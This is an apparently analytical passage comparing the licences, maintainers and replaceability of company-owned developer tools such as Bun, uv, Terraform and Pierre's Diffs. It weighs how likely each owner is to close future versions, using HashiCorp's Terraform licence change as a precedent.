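| Tool | Licence | Who maintains it | How hard it is to replace | The owner's need for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | MIT before and after the purchase | Anthropic's team, with help from outsiders and bots | Node.js runs most of the same programs, but not Bun's special functions | Very high, because Claude Code runs on it |
| uv | MIT or Apache 2.0 at the announcement | Mainly Astral's staff | Possible with pip and other tools, usually at lower speed | Moderate, as a tool for Codex to use |
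| Terraform | MPL, then the Business Source License | HashiCorp's staff, with outsiders maintaining many plugins | Fairly easy now that OpenTofu exists | Very high, as one of HashiCorp's main products |
| Diffs and Trees | Apache 2.0 | Pierre's staff | Easy for small diffs, hard for CodeView and Edit mode | High, because the Codex app displays files and changes with them |

No good figures exist for how many outsiders can approve changes to these projects. The five npm maintainers of Diffs are presumably all Pierre employees. If so, Diffs depends as heavily on its owner as Terraform did.

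Pierre's licence would make it easier to close future versions than it was for HashiCorp, which had to rely on an agreement with its contributors to move their code out of the MPL. A fork of Diffs would also be much cheaper than OpenTofu, because Diffs is far smaller and needs no plugin registry. But the companies that use Diffs sell coding agents and editors, and few would go out of business without it, so they have less reason to pay for a fork.

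When a company needs a tool it owns, there is good reason to expect the company to maintain it. Bun's announcement of its sale to Anthropic said: "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." OpenAI has a similar reason to fix Diffs, but both companies can benefit from their fixes without publishing them. HashiCorp depended on Terraform more than anyone, and partly for that reason it stopped releasing new versions under an open-source license.

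Competition is probably a better guide to whether a tool stays open. OpenCode, a rival of Claude Code, also runs on Bun, so Anthropic has spent a year maintaining part of a competitor's product. That is the most encouraging precedent for Anthropic's own use of Diffs. Still, few people choose a coding agent for its JavaScript runtime. They can see whether its review screen is good, so OpenAI would gain more from keeping a new Diffs feature to itself than Anthropic would from doing the same with Bun.

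A year is also a short time to judge an owner by. HashiCorp kept Terraform under an open licence for nine years before changing it, so anyone who judged the company on the first year would have been too optimistic. If an owner had a 10% chance of closing a tool each year, the tool would have a 90% chance of staying open for one year but only a 35% chance of staying open for ten. Bun's record so far is almost as likely under an owner like that as under one that would never change the licence.
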